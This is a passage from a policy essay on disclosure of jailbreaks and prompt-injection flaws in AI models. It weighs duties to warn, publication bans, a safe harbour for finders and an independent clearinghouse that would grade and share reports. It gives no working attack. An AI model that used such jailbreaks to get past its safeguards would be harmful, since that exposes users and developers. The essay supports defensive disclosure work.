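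If the researcher tells only one company about her jailbreak, the other two remain exposed unless that company warns them. Frontier Model Forum members can already share such information under a voluntary agreement announced in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to leading models, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. A company that hasn't signed it may not be warned.

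A broad duty to warn everyone affected would be hard to meet. To find out who is affected, the first company might have to test its competitors' models, which the competitors' terms might forbid. Each additional recipient could also leak the details. A narrower duty would apply only when the finder had named other products or the company had confirmed that the technique worked on them. The company could meet this duty by telling a trusted coordinator.

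*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a similar coordinator for evidence that a model has abilities useful for both attack and defence. The coordinator would receive mandatory or voluntary reports and pass the important ones to people who could prepare. War on the Rocks finds that several recent proposals call for more structured channels between government and industry.

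The Chinese system may help security companies detect attacks before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso think this is possible if the companies can read all the reports, but could not confirm that they can. American security companies usually learn of an unpublished flaw only when someone uses it against their customers. But at least one foreign company that reported its flaws to a Chinese database said it received no reports about its products in return. A duty to tell the government about flaws does little for other makers unless the government must also warn them.

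A duty to warn users makes sense only where they can protect themselves, which is more often true of prompt injection than of jailbreaks.

### Should finders have to stay silent until a fix exists?

Early publication can lead to attacks within a day, as it did with the Linux flaw Dirty Frag. A legal ban on early publication might deter some finders.

But a ban would remove the deadline that makes slow companies act. A company could keep a flaw out of the news by not fixing it. For a jailbreak with no complete fix, the ban might never end.

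In China, a finder who wants to publish must first deal with the company, which then has to tell the ministry. In Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China*, Cary describes the government as piggybacking on the rewards that private companies pay researchers. Companies and finders often disagree about how serious a flaw is, so China's rule against exaggeration could turn an honest disagreement into an offence.

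In the United States, a general ban on publishing vulnerabilities would probably fail in court on free-speech grounds. It would also be hardest to enforce against people who post exploits under pseudonyms, while most researchers say they already coordinate with makers. SecurityWeek has reported Katie Moussouris's view that the United States should resist copying China's reporting rules. The ban on publication is the most important part of those rules to resist.

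### A safe harbour in exchange for waiting

Lawmakers can instead protect finders who wait. Under a statutory safe harbour, nobody could sue or prosecute a finder who took no more data than she needed, told the maker promptly and withheld the details for a set period. A finder who published early would lose this protection, but publishing would not in itself be a crime.

The period should end on a fixed date even if the maker has done nothing. Otherwise the safe harbour would have the same weakness as Belgium's exemption, which lets the national cybersecurity centre decide when a finder may publish. For a jailbreak without a complete fix, the law could protect a finder who published her success rates and a general description but still withheld the prompt.

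The proposal that Johnson summarises would require companies to offer safe harbours. These would help protect researchers from lawsuits, and from account closures if the rules covered them, but only a statute could also bind prosecutors.

Makers might want protection too. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes giving companies immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and published information about their practices. A company with immunity would have less reason to hide a report. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that it would also have less reason to do more than the rules require, and that safety practices could stop improving while people still understand the risks poorly. Victims would also lose their claims. Protecting finders is easier to justify because victims would lose much less.

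### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a body outside the companies and the government to handle jailbreak reports, much as CERT/CC does for software. It would have four functions:

1. It would accept reports all year, check who was submitting them and set limited confidentiality terms.
2. It would grade every jailbreak by the same published standard, with outside specialists to judge how dangerous the answers were.
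3. It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would also help developers share defences, for example by hosting data for training filters.
4. After the embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long fixes took.

This would solve most of the researcher's problem, since she could send one report and know when she could publish. An important difference from the CNAS plan is that the NSA would not help decide when to tell the public.

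Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participating companies to fund the rewards, but they don't explain who would pay for the staff and secure computers. The rewards need not be a large expense, since 100 universal jailbreaks would cost $5 million at OpenAI's current top rate of $50,000. But relying on companies for money would make it harder for the clearinghouse to stay independent, because a company that disliked its grades could threaten to stop paying. A compulsory levy based on revenue would remove that threat. Public funding would too, but it would expose the clearinghouse to political pressure.

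The proposal also leaves open who would be liable for a leak. A clearinghouse would be an attractive target because it would hold working prompts and dangerous answers from several companies. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by keeping no copy by default, but a body that grades jailbreaks and hosts training data has to keep copies. Under ordinary negligence law, victims might be able to sue a clearinghouse that stored the material carelessly, but a small non-profit could not pay the damages from a catastrophe. Full immunity would give it less reason to be careful. A better arrangement would limit its liability only if it met strict security standards, deleted dangerous answers after grading them and carried insurance funded by the levy.

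AI companies might not join a reporting system voluntarily. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* says that only a few organisations have agreed to receive reports from FLARE-AI at its demonstration stage. Published repair times would make a slow company look bad, and a company that refused to join could look safer because nobody had counted its jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that each company promise to adopt a shared severity standard if its competitors do. That helps with companies that fear being first, but not with those that prefer to receive no reports.

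A legal duty to answer reports could make joining the clearinghouse more attractive. Large developers could meet the duty either by joining or by running their own channel to a set standard. The clearinghouse could still accept reports about companies that chose their own channel, and publish how long each took to reply.
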